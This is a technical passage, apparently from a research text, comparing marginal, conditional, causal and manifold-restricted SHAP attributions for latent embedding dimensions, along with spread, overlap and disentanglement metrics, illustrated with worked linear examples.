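If the readout uses two correlated dimensions, conditional SHAP moves their attributions closer together. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, simulated the readout $z_1 + 2z_2 + 3z_3$ at an input where every coordinate is 1. Marginal SHAP gives 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. If $z_2$ and $z_3$ have correlation $\rho$, the conditional values are 1, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the last two dimensions get about 2.5 each, which hides the difference in their weights.

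With more dimensions, the conditional calculation needs the average of the missing coordinates for every possible group of known ones. For normally distributed latents with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_{\bar S} \mid z_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(z_S - \mu_S).$$

Plugging these averages into a linear readout gives its expected output. The number of groups still doubles with each added dimension, but Chen and colleagues showed that for a linear readout, all the heavy computation goes into two matrices that do not depend on the input. A researcher can compute them once and then explain each input with a few multiplications.

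### What conditional SHAP does to encoding B

For the input with $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $u = -1$, where the readout returns $t = 0.371$, the groups have these values:

| Known coordinates | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 0 | 0.600 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0.300 |
| $t$ | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| $a$, $b$ | 0 | 0.900 |
| $a$, $t$ | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| $b$, $t$ | 0.371 | 0.371 |
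| $a$, $b$, $t$ | 0.371 | 0.371 |

Knowing $a$ changes the conditional value only when $t$ is still unknown, and it then adds $0.6a$ whether or not $b$ is known. In a random ordering $a$ comes before $t$ half the time, so the SHAP value of $a$ is $0.3a$, and likewise that of $b$ is $0.3b$. The rest, $t - 0.3a - 0.3b$, goes to $t$. For this input the SHAP values of $a$, $b$ and $t$ are 0.3, 0.15 and −0.079. The readout uses only $t$, but $t$ gets a small negative value, and the values of $a$ and $b$ add up to more than the whole prediction.

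The mean absolute conditional SHAP values over all inputs are 0.239, 0.239 and 0.541, which gives a profile of (0.23, 0.23, 0.53). The marginal profile was (0, 0, 1). The encoder and readout are the same in both cases, and the prediction is entirely direct. A researcher who saw only the conditional profile would find almost half of the credit on two dimensions that represent other quantities, and might well conclude that the model partly infers the target from its correlates.

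Zheng and Raskutti describe the same effect in a chain, where $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ influences the target. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add nothing to the prediction, yet their Shapley values are positive. If every link adds noise of variance 1 and we measure value by explained variance, $X_3$ alone explains all 3 units of explainable variance, but the Shapley values are 0.33 for $X_1$, 0.83 for $X_2$ and 1.83 for $X_3$.

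In encodings A and C the coordinates are independent, so conditional SHAP leaves their profiles unchanged.

### Explaining the readout or explaining the data

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider it plainly wrong to credit a feature the model doesn't use. Their example has two binary features that are always equal and a model that returns the value of the first. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average, and conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25.

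Janzing and colleagues explain that this does not violate the null player axiom, by which a player who adds nothing receives nothing. The axiom applies to the game, and in the conditional game the second feature adds something, because knowing it moves the expected output from 0.5 to 1. A feature that the model ignores is therefore not necessarily a null player in a game built from that model.

Their argument for marginal SHAP is causal. A program's inputs cause its output, and we can test the effect of one input by setting its value, which doesn't change the others. We should therefore draw the missing features from their marginal distribution. On this view, the marginal formula is the right definition, and researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distribution better are making it worse.

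Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, had proposed such an improvement. They hold that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. But they measure accuracy by closeness to the conditional Shapley values, the standard that Janzing and colleagues reject, so their examples cannot show which standard is right. The disagreement has continued since. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves the marginal one aside.

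Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on whether a researcher wants to explain the model or the data. They describe marginal SHAP as "true to the model" and conditional SHAP as "true to the data". They tested this argument in two settings.

In the first example, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell far more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. The test favored the marginal ranking by construction, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is the drop in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. The example still illustrates that an applicant who wants a different decision gains nothing by changing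 a feature the bank's model doesn't use.

The second setting was biology, where the particular regression is of little interest in itself. Chen and colleagues took real RNA-sequencing data from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of those genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty drives most weights to exactly zero. A Lasso tends to select a few genes from each correlated group, and they may be the wrong ones. Conditional SHAP spreads credit over the whole group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes than the marginal ranking.

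Chen and colleagues also replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which penalises squared weights as well and so shares weight among correlated genes. Marginal SHAP then recovered more true genes than it had with the Lasso. They report "similar efficacy" for this combination and for the Lasso with conditional SHAP, so the result does not show that marginal SHAP is better. However, computing the conditional matrices took six hours, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

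They also showed that conditional SHAP can credit a feature that was never an input. A linear model predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When the researchers added body mass index to the list of features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit and reduced the shares of the others. They think this could help detect bias, since a model may rely on a sensitive attribute through its correlates even after the attribute itself is removed. For latent dimensions, the conditional profile therefore depends on which coordinates the researcher lists.

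### Impossible latent vectors

The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it runs the model on inputs that could not occur. In encoding B, suppose the known coordinates are $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1.5$ and the background supplies $t = -1$. Each value is ordinary on its own, but together they require $u = -5.3$, which a normal distribution produces less than once in ten million draws. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives an example with images. If a classifier labels pictures full of black pixels as "dog", and the explainer blacks out missing pixels, the explanation of a real dog picture partly describes how the classifier handles black pixels.

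The data manifold is the region where real data lie. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) built a test with a known right answer. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden binary value. In outliers, the first five features read the opposite value instead. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, found every outlier. A correct explanation should give those five features the five largest SHAP values. Marginal explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases with the least noise and in two thirds with the most, because they mix features from different data points, which itself creates outliers. Conditional explanations had a much lower error rate.

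A linear readout avoids this danger because it is the same linear function everywhere, but another problem remains. Frye and colleagues point out that when features satisfy an exact constraint, many different formulas give identical predictions on all real data, and marginal SHAP explains each formula differently.

Suppose an encoder has four latent dimensions, $a$, $b$, $u$ and $t$. One readout copies $t$ and another computes $0.6a + 0.6b + 0.529u$. They agree on every input. The marginal profile of the first is (0, 0, 0, 1) and that of the second is (0.35, 0.35, 0.31, 0). Conditional SHAP gives both readouts the same profile, (0.22, 0.22, 0.19, 0.37). (A readout fitted with a very light penalty on squared weights would put half of its weight on each route, and its marginal SHAP values would then equal the conditional ones, much as with the Elastic Net.)

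People can exploit this freedom. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to penalize dependence on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but its marginal SHAP value for sex was zero. Conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks.

They also proved that when the model is as good as possible, the value conditional SHAP assigns to a group of features becomes the true probability of the outcome given only those features. The credit then reflects how well each feature predicts the outcome and no longer depends on the model. In a dataset on drug use, they used ten other yes-or-no answers to predict whether people had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 groups of answers and computed Shapley values from the forests'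 accuracies. These values agreed with the conditional SHAP values of a single forest.

### What the repairs cost

Conditional SHAP needs the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which nobody knows for a real embedding. Frye and colleagues offer two estimators. One trains a generative model to fill in missing features, and the other trains a surrogate network $g$ to predict the model's output from a partly masked input, by minimising

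$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(z) - g(z_S))^2\bigr]$$

over inputs and randomly chosen groups. By their own account, the surrogate performs well and is stable but is less flexible. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that the surrogate is harder to train than the model it explains. More importantly, better estimation does nothing about credit for unused features. A perfect estimator would return exactly the misleading profile of encoding B.

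Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise, ManifoldShap. It draws missing features in the marginal way but discards the mixtures that fall outside a region $\mathcal{Z}$ where real data lie:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z_S, z'_{\bar S}) \mid (z_S, z'_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr].$$

(This is the case in which setting one feature leaves the others unchanged. The general definition allows for causal links among features.)

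Their simulation had two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a target equal to the first feature. They explained 500 inputs and counted how often the irrelevant second feature received more credit than the first. They then made the model depend heavily on the second feature, but only outside the region holding 99.9% of the data, and its test error stayed at zero.

| Method | Irrelevant feature ranked first, original model | Same, altered model |
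|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional SHAP | over 30% | not stated |

The 4% comes from the restriction. When the second feature is known, discarding implausible mixtures removes the values of the first feature that do not fit with it, so the average output moves as it would with conditional SHAP. A very large region turns ManifoldShap back into marginal SHAP. A smaller region makes it safer from odd model behaviour but worse at ignoring unused features. Taufiq and colleagues say that this weakness is most evident when the data fill only a thin part of the feature space. This is likely to be the case for large embeddings with many redundant coordinates.

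Another proposal, from *Threading the Needle*, multiplies the model's output by the density of the data, so that unlikely combinations of feature values get little weight. Taufiq and colleagues found that this fails for the model $\exp(x_1^2/2)$ with two independent standard normal features. The density cancels the model's dependence on $x_1$, so the only feature that matters gets no attribution. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes another family of value functions, which replace the conditional expectation with a projection that accounts for dependence between features. It notes that theoretical criteria for choosing among value functions have emerged only recently.

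### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the words "direct" and "indirect" for something else. Their value function is the expected output when somebody *sets* the known features to their values, and lets the consequences spread to other features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

A feature's credit then has two parts. The direct effect is the change in output from the feature's own value, with the distribution of the missing features held fixed. The indirect effect is the change from the feature's influence on those missing features. Marginal SHAP includes only direct effects.

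Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, and season influences temperature. Setting the season changes the expected temperature, so season receives an indirect effect, with the same factor of ½ as in the conditional formula. If two features are correlated only because of a common cause, setting one does not change the other, and the feature the model doesn't use gets zero attribution. Conditional SHAP gives the same attributions in both cases because the correlations are the same.

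Heskes and colleagues used real data from Washington, D.C., to compare a day in October 2012 with one in December 2012. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. Marginal SHAP explained both predictions in nearly the same way, based on temperature. Causal SHAP also attributed part of each prediction to season, reflecting the fact that 13 °C is cold for early October and warm for December.

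These effects depend on paths between features, so they do not show whether a target has a representation. In encoding A, the readout infers the target entirely from the proxies, so the prediction is indirect, but the effects of $a$ and $b$ on the output are all direct in the sense of Heskes and colleagues, since neither influences the other. In encoding B, the prediction is direct, but the credit that $a$ and $b$ receive is all indirect effect if they cause $t$ in the world and we treat the coordinates as if they were those quantities.

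Causal Shapley values may also have no advantage over marginal ones for an embedding. An encoder usually computes its latent dimensions in parallel from the same input, so they share a common cause but do not affect one another. Overwriting one coordinate therefore leaves the others unchanged, and the causal Shapley values for such coordinates equal the marginal ones.

### Credit without correlation

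Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that Shapley attributions are ambiguous unless one knows the causal structure behind the data. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose. At the same glucose level, a model given both glucose and carbohydrates predicts that diabetes is less likely after a larger breakfast, because the breakfast explains the reading. The Shapley values for carbohydrates therefore make a large breakfast look protective against diabetes, although the two are independent in the example.

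A suppressor is a feature that helps a model by removing noise from another feature. Latent spaces can have them too. Suppose one coordinate stores $g = t + c$, where $t$ is the target and $c$ is an unrelated quantity of the same variance, and another coordinate stores $c$ itself. The best readout is $g - c$, and the coordinate for $c$ gets 41% of the marginal profile and 31% of the conditional one. This coordinate has no correlation with the target, so it cannot be a proxy for it. But because it also helps predict another quantity, both profiles look like indirect prediction.

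Martin and Haufe's remedy is to condition on the feature under study and intervene on the others, so that the credit in each group is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

Breakfast then gets an attribution of zero. In a protein dataset with a published causal graph, the same change restored a slight positive association that ordinary Shapley values had obscured. But the method needs the causal graph and two fitted models for every feature and group, and Martin and Haufe say it does not scale in its current form. They also note that a causal graph requires variables with a fixed meaning, which raw data such as images usually lack. For latent dimensions, checking whether each credited coordinate correlates with the target at all would catch the simple case above.

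### Which variant to use on latent dimensions

Marginal SHAP is the better choice for showing which latent dimensions a readout relies on. We suspect indirect prediction only because the target correlates with quantities that the encoder represents anyway. Because of that correlation, conditional SHAP credits the dimensions that encode those quantities, even if the readout doesn't use them. We should therefore expect a diffuse conditional profile whether the prediction is direct or indirect, so it is poor evidence for either.

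The marginal profile has its own weakness because it describes only one fitted readout. When latent dimensions are nearly redundant, another readout with the same accuracy may have a very different profile, so it is worth fitting several. A non-linear readout's behavior on mixed latent vectors also needs to be checked.

Chen and colleagues hope to avoid choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP by re-expressing the model in terms of independent factors, for which the two agree. This does not solve the problem for an analysis of dedicated dimensions, because the order in which we adjust the coordinates determines whether the target has a dimension of its own. If we make the coordinates of encoding B independent by subtracting from $t$ whatever $a$ and $b$ predict, the third coordinate becomes a multiple of $u$, which turns B into C. If we keep $t$ and adjust $a$ and $b$ instead, the profile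 stays at (0, 0, 1).

Conditional expectations are still useful before the Shapley formula averages them. When the proxies are themselves latent dimensions, as here, we can compare the value of the group $\{a, b\}$ with the value of all three coordinates. The difference is 0 in encoding A, where the prediction is indirect, and $0.529u$, or 28% of the target's variance, in B and C, where it is direct. Neither kind of profile separates the indirect prediction from the direct ones.

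## Measuring spread and overlap

Researchers usually present SHAP results as a bar chart of the ten or twenty features with the largest mean absolute values. Such a chart can hide how diffuse a profile is. Suppose one latent dimension accounts for half of the attribution and 50 others account for 1% each. A chart of the top ten shows one tall bar and nine short ones, and leaves out 41% of the attribution. It looks like the profile of a target with a dedicated dimension. The chart also covers only one target, so it cannot show whether the same dimensions help predict other targets.

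### Spread within one target

The simplest measure is the top-$k$ share, the sum of the $k$ largest shares in the profile. It depends on the choice of $k$. Two other measures use the whole profile, where $P_j$ is the share of dimension $j$. They are the entropy $H$ and the effective number of dimensions $N$:

$$H = -\sum_j P_j \ln P_j, \qquad N = \frac{1}{\sum_j P_j^2}.$$

The entropy is 0 when one dimension has all the attribution, and $\ln M$ when $M$ dimensions share it equally. The effective number $N$ is easier to interpret. If $m$ dimensions have equal shares and the rest have none, the squared shares add up to $1/m$, so $N = m$.

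For the target $t$ in the running example, the marginal profiles give:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Top-2 share | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Effective number | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

C has a more diffuse profile than A, even though the prediction from C is direct and the one from A is indirect. A larger effective number therefore does not mean that a prediction is more indirect. The effective number also depends on the SHAP variant. For example, the conditional profile of B has an effective number of 2.6.

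Small shares affect the entropy more than they affect $N$. In the bar-chart example, $N$ is 3.9, but $e^H$, the effective number based on entropy, is 14. The difference matters when the small shares are noise. The overfitted readout from encoding A, with 50 noise dimensions and 200 training examples, has an $N$ of about 11 and an $e^H$ of about 22, although only two dimensions carry information about the target.

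### Overlap between targets

To measure overlap, we fit a readout for each target and put the profiles side by side in a matrix, with a row for each latent dimension and a column for each target. A column shows where one target gets its prediction from. A row shows which targets a dimension serves (work on satellite embeddings sorts dimensions into specialists and generalists this way). The cosine similarity of two columns $P$ and $Q$ is

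$$\cos(P, Q) = \frac{\sum_j P_j Q_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j P_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j Q_j^2}}.$$

The similarity between two targets' profiles is 0 if the targets use entirely different dimensions and 1 if the profiles are identical. The readout for $a$ copies the first coordinate in all three encodings, so its profile is (1, 0, 0). The similarity between the profiles of $t$ and $a$ is 0.71 in A, 0 in B and 0.60 in C.

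In A and C, the coordinates are independent and the weights positive, so the cosine also equals the correlation between the *predictions* of $t$ and $a$. The true correlation is 0.6. The predictions from C match it, while those from A are too strongly correlated, as with the fatty acids in milk. In B, the predictions also have a correlation of 0.6, but the cosine is 0 because the correlation is between the coordinates themselves.

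Comparing one pair of targets at a time can understate overlap. If a readout infers a target equally from nine independent proxies, each with its own dimension, the target's similarity with each proxy is 0.33, even though the prediction is entirely indirect. Adding up the target's attribution over all the dimensions that any of the proxies use helps. That total is 100% in A, 0% in B and 69% in C. In a real embedding, most dimensions have a small share of the attribution for every target, so the researcher has to decide how large a share counts as use.

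### Why the indirect reading needs both

A target can have a diffuse profile that doesn't overlap with any other target's. For example, an encoder might store an angle as its sine and cosine, on two dimensions that nothing else uses. Predicting the angle requires both dimensions, but the prediction has no proxy to go through, so the spread is no reason to call the prediction indirect.

Profiles can also overlap without being spread out. If a single total-fat coordinate dominated the fatty-acid profiles, their effective numbers and similarities would both be near 1, so a researcher who looked only for diffuse profiles would miss these indirect predictions.

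Inferring indirect prediction from a *diffuse* attribution still requires both spread and overlap. Spread suggests that the target has no dimension of its own, and overlap connects the dimensions used to predict it to other quantities. Even together they don't prove that prediction is indirect, because Encoding C has both properties and its prediction is direct.

### Completeness and disentanglement

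Research on disentangled representations has used similar measures for years. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, start from the same kind of matrix, with known factors of variation as the targets. Their completeness score measures whether a single dimension captures a factor, and their disentanglement score measures whether a dimension captures at most one factor. Let $P_{jk}$ be the share of dimension $j$ in the profile of target $k$, with $M$ dimensions and $K$ targets, and let $q_{jk}$ be the same numbers rescaled so that each row adds up to 1. Then

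$$\text{completeness}_k = 1 + \frac{\sum_j P_{jk}\ln P_{jk}}{\ln M}, \qquad \text{disentanglement}_j = 1 + \frac{\sum_k q_{jk}\ln q_{jk}}{\ln K}.$$

Completeness is therefore the entropy of a column, rescaled so that 1 means all the importance falls on one dimension and 0 means it is spread evenly over all of them. Disentanglement is the same measure applied to a row. The overall disentanglement score is an average over dimensions, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance.

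With $a$, $b$ and $t$ as the targets, the scores for the running example are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of $t$ | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Overall disentanglement | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Both scores depend on choices unrelated to how the encoder represents $t$. Completeness depends on the number of latent dimensions. The profile (0.50, 0.50, 0) has a completeness of 0.37, but adding 125 unused dimensions raises it to 0.86, while the effective number stays at 2.0. Disentanglement depends on the list of targets. If we leave $t$ off the list, encoding A scores a perfect 1 because each of its two useful dimensions is then used for only one target.

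Eastwood and Williams measured importance without SHAP, using either the absolute weights of a Lasso or how often a random forest split on each dimension. They rendered 200,000 pictures of a teapot with five independent factors (two viewing angles and three colour values) and compared four encoders with ten dimensions each. Principal component analysis came last with both regressors, but the scores depended a good deal on the regressor. A variational autoencoder had a disentanglement of 0.67 with the Lasso and 0.86 with the forest.

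They also note that completeness and disentanglement are not valid when the data determine the factors only up to a rotation, because the direction of each axis is then arbitrary. Prediction error is still valid. Rotating encoding C so that one of its coordinates is exactly $t$ reduces the effective number from 3.0 to 1.0 without changing what a linear readout can predict.

### What later work found wrong with the scores

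Some objections concern the arithmetic. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, imagine 11 dimensions and 11 factors, where each dimension gives 0.8 of its importance to its own factor and 0.02 to each of the others. Most people would call this nearly disentangled, but the score is only 0.6 because many small shares add up to a large increase in entropy. The effective number of factors per dimension is 1.6, which seems a fairer description. In their second example, one dimension captures a factor perfectly and the other captures almost nothing, yet the score is 0.957 because the weighted average gives the second dimension almost no weight.

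An encoder can also drop a factor altogether. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that a dropped factor has no importance anywhere in the matrix, so it disappears from both averages and the scores approach 1. But in one of their own simulations, the disentanglement score declined steadily as they dropped factors. Normalisation may explain the discrepancy. If each column has to add up to 1, as in an attribution profile, a missing factor still has a full column, filled with noise. Either way, the scores are hard to interpret without the accuracy for each target.

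Joshi and colleagues built their encoders by formula instead of training them, so they knew the right answer in every test. When they mixed five factors linearly into more and more dimensions, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42, with 1.5 dimensions per factor, to about 0.80, with ten, even though every factor was as mixed as before. The opposite error can occur when one factor is a function of another, such as its cube. A non-linear readout can then predict either factor from either coordinate. If it divides the importance between the two coordinates, the score falls even though each factor has its own dimension.

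Correlated factors cause problems for all such scores, but some evidence favors those of Eastwood and Williams. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) cites a study in which their scores detected that an encoder had mixed two correlated factors, while most other metrics did not.

In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) extended the original framework and tested how much the readout matters. For neural-network readouts, they measured importance with SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's predictive performance among its features. For random forests, they used the forest's built-in importance. On photographs of a robotic arm, raw pixels had a disentanglement score of 0.22 with the neural network and 0.84 with the forest. The representation was the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the readout and the importance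 measure.

Their test with mixed labels bears on the indirect reading. They mixed the true factors linearly so that each was spread evenly over all the dimensions. Readouts could still recover the factors essentially perfectly, but disentanglement was only 0.11 to 0.17. A representation can therefore score very low on disentanglement and still contain full information about every target.

They also suggest replacing SAGE with the mean absolute attributions used in an attribution profile, because a dimension that helps on some inputs and hurts on others can have a SAGE value of zero.

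Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, raise two other objections. First, common metrics match each factor to its most informative dimension without checking whether that dimension is already matched to another factor. Second, most of them miss information that exists only in combinations of dimensions. For example, if a factor is 1 exactly when two binary dimensions differ, neither dimension alone gives any information about it. A linear readout would give both dimensions zero weight, so its SHAP profile would miss them too.

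Their remedy, neuron knockout, assigns each factor its own dimension, removes that dimension, trains a new network on the rest and records the loss in accuracy. For $t$, knockout removes the third coordinate in every encoding. This is the same as the earlier comparison of $\{a, b\}$ with all three coordinates, so it separates A from B and C. Knockout is more informative than either score, but it measures lost performance and is no longer an attribution.

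### What to compare a number with

An effective number of 40 or a similarity of 0.6 means little by itself. The most basic comparison is with a shuffled target. The researcher randomly reassigns the target's values among the inputs, refits the readout, recomputes the profile and repeats this many times. The results show how much spread and overlap to expect when the target is unrelated to the inputs.

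They can look surprisingly like real structure. A linear readout trained on a shuffled target has weights that are pure noise. If the weights are normally distributed and the latent dimensions are independent and standardised, the effective number is about 64% of the number of dimensions, or 81 for an embedding with 128. Two such readouts, trained on unrelated shuffled targets, have profiles with a similarity of about 0.64. That is between the values for encodings A and C, and it arises only because shares cannot be negative. For a linear readout the signed weights are a useful check, since positive and negative products cancel and unrelated targets have a similarity near 0. (A Lasso may set every weight to zero on a shuffled target, in which case there is no profile to compare.)

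Joshi and colleagues recommend the reverse of this test, which keeps the targets and replaces the embedding with random numbers. The disentanglement score was moderately inflated when the embedding had many dimensions relative to the number of samples. Another common score, which pairs each factor with its most correlated dimension, reached 0.83 on noise in one setting.

Comparing a target's profile with that of a shuffled target shows only whether it differs from noise, and almost any well-predicted target will pass. A stricter test compares it with the profiles of other targets that the readout predicts about equally well. Accuracy has to match because a poorly predicted target has a noisier profile. Suppose one of 128 independent dimensions holds the target exactly, the recorded target values contain measurement error, and we fit an ordinary least-squares readout to 1,000 examples. The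 effective number of dimensions is about 4.5 if the error leaves 90% of the variance predictable, but about 39 if it leaves only 20%, even though the encoder still has a dedicated dimension for the target.

The comparison targets should use the same type of readout and the same number of examples, and ideally include some that the encoder is known to represent directly. If attributions for those targets are just as diffuse, spread is normal for this encoder and is not evidence that a particular target is predicted indirectly.

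The third comparison is with repeated training. Retraining the readout with new seeds shows how far the profile depends on one fit. Retraining the encoder with new seeds shows whether the finding holds for the training method in general. Profiles from different encoder runs are not directly comparable, because dimension 7 in one run has no particular relation to dimension 7 in another, but effective numbers and similarities between targets can still be compared.

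The effective number should be calculated for each run before averaging. If two latent dimensions are copies of each other, one run's readout may use only the first and another's only the second. Each profile then has an effective number of 1, but their average has an effective number of 2.

### Correlated features and retrained networks

In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) measured how much attributions vary between training runs. Their features were sea surface temperatures in 460 grid cells, not latent dimensions. They generated artificial temperature maps with a realistic correlation structure, then strengthened the correlations in steps to get nine datasets. The target was a sum of one non-linear function per cell, so the correct attribution for each cell was known. They trained ten networks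 on each dataset, differing only in their random starting weights, and repeated the experiment with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million examples.

KernelSHAP and a simpler method that multiplies each input by its gradient gave very similar explanations of the networks. Stronger correlation between features did not reduce the average agreement between the attributions and the correct answer, but it made that agreement much more variable, and the ten networks also differed more from one another. With a million examples, the problem nearly disappeared. The attributions also spread over more cells as correlation increased, so correlation alone can make a profile more diffuse.

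The variation could have come from SHAP failing on correlated features or from the networks learning different functions. Krell and colleagues favour the second explanation. When they changed the inputs and checked whether the prediction changed in line with the attributions, stronger correlation did not generally make the results worse. They also compared running SHAP on whole blocks of neighbouring cells with adding up the SHAP values of the cells in each block. The results were almost identical, which would be unlikely if SHAP were dividing credit badly within the blocks.

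Where the ten networks' attributions agreed, they also tended to be close to the correct attribution. Agreement is useful for latent dimensions, where nobody knows the correct attribution, but it doesn't guarantee that an attribution is right, because networks can also agree when they share a bias. The target here was a simple sum and all the networks had the same architecture. Krell and colleagues say the relationship needs testing on other data and architectures.

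Moving from single cells to two-by-two blocks brought the attributions much closer to the correct answer, because the networks mostly disagreed about which of several neighbouring cells to use. Latent dimensions have no neighbours, but a researcher can group strongly correlated dimensions, add up their SHAP values for each input, and recalculate the effective number from the groups. The correlation threshold should be high, since in encoding B a threshold below 0.6 would group $t$ with $a$ and $b$ and hide the target's dedicated dimension.

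## What produces a diffuse attribution

A readout that has to infer a target from several proxies will usually have a diffuse profile that overlaps with the proxies' own profiles. A researcher can infer indirect prediction from such a profile only if other causes are rare, but several are ordinary consequences of how people train encoders and readouts.

### Why indirect prediction spreads credit

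For any readout $g$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(t - g(z))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(t - \mathbb{E}[t \mid z])^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[t \mid z] - g(z))^2\bigr].$$

The first part is the same for every readout. The second is zero only if $g(z) = \mathbb{E}[t \mid z]$, so the best readout returns the expected target given the embedding. Suppose the embedding contains the proxies $p$ but not the target's own part, so that nothing else in $z$ helps to predict $t$ once we know the proxies. Then $\mathbb{E}[t \mid z] = \mathbb{E}[t \mid p]$, so the best readout returns the expected target given the proxies.

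In encoding A this is $0.6a + 0.6b$, because $u$ averages 0 whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. The equal weights give the profile (0.50, 0.50, 0). If the weights were 0.8 and 0.3, the profile would be (0.73, 0.27, 0). Accuracy stops at 72% because the embedding contains nothing about $u$, so more data or a more flexible readout would not raise it.

The proxies don't need dimensions of their own. As long as the expected target is linear in the proxies, the readout for $t$ is $0.6\,\mathbb{E}[a \mid z] + 0.6\,\mathbb{E}[b \mid z]$. This is a scaled sum of the readouts for $a$ and $b$, so it is spread over the same dimensions as they are. If an encoder spreads $a$ evenly over ten dimensions and $b$ evenly over ten others, the effective number of dimensions for $t$ is 20.

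The argument holds only if at least two proxies have comparable weights, and a proxy's weight can be very different from its correlation with the target. Suppose $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and the target has a correlation of 0.6 with $a$ and 0.48 with $b$. The correlation between $a$ and $b$ fully accounts for the 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6), so the best weights are 0.6 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. All the attribution then goes to $a$, even though the prediction is indirect and the target has two substantial correlates.

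### Axes that do not line up with the target

Encoding C contains everything about the target. We can rotate it by 45 degrees in the plane of $a$ and $u$, which gives the coordinates

$$r_1 = \frac{a+u}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad r_2 = b, \qquad r_3 = \frac{a-u}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The rotation loses no information, since $a = (r_1 + r_3)/\sqrt 2$ and $u = (r_1 - r_3)/\sqrt 2$. If $a$, $b$ and $u$ are normally distributed, the new coordinates are also independent with variance 1. Substituting them into the formula for the target gives

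$$t = \frac{0.6 + 0.529}{\sqrt 2}\,r_1 + 0.6\,r_2 + \frac{0.6 - 0.529}{\sqrt 2}\,r_3 = 0.798\,r_1 + 0.6\,r_2 + 0.050\,r_3.$$

The weights add up to 1.449, and dividing by this total gives the profile:

| Encoding | Attribution profile | Effective number | Variance of $t$ explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | 2.0 | 72% |
| C | (0.35, 0.35, 0.31) | 3.0 | 100% |
| C, rotated | (0.55, 0.41, 0.03) | 2.1 | 100% |

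After the rotation, C's profile is almost the same as A's. It also overlaps with the profiles of other targets, because $r_1$ now gets half the credit for predicting $a$, and $r_2$ gets all the credit for predicting $b$. The score still separates the two encodings, but only because the example has no measurement error.

Rotation can also make an indirect prediction look direct. If we rotate encoding A by 45 degrees in the plane of $a$ and $b$, one coordinate becomes $(a+b)/\sqrt 2$. The best readout is 0.849 times this coordinate, so the profile is (1, 0, 0), as concentrated as encoding B's. The readout still explains only 72% of the variance.

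For a linear readout of independent, normally distributed dimensions with variance 1, the effective number has a simple formula in terms of the weights:

$$N = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j |w_j|\bigr)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

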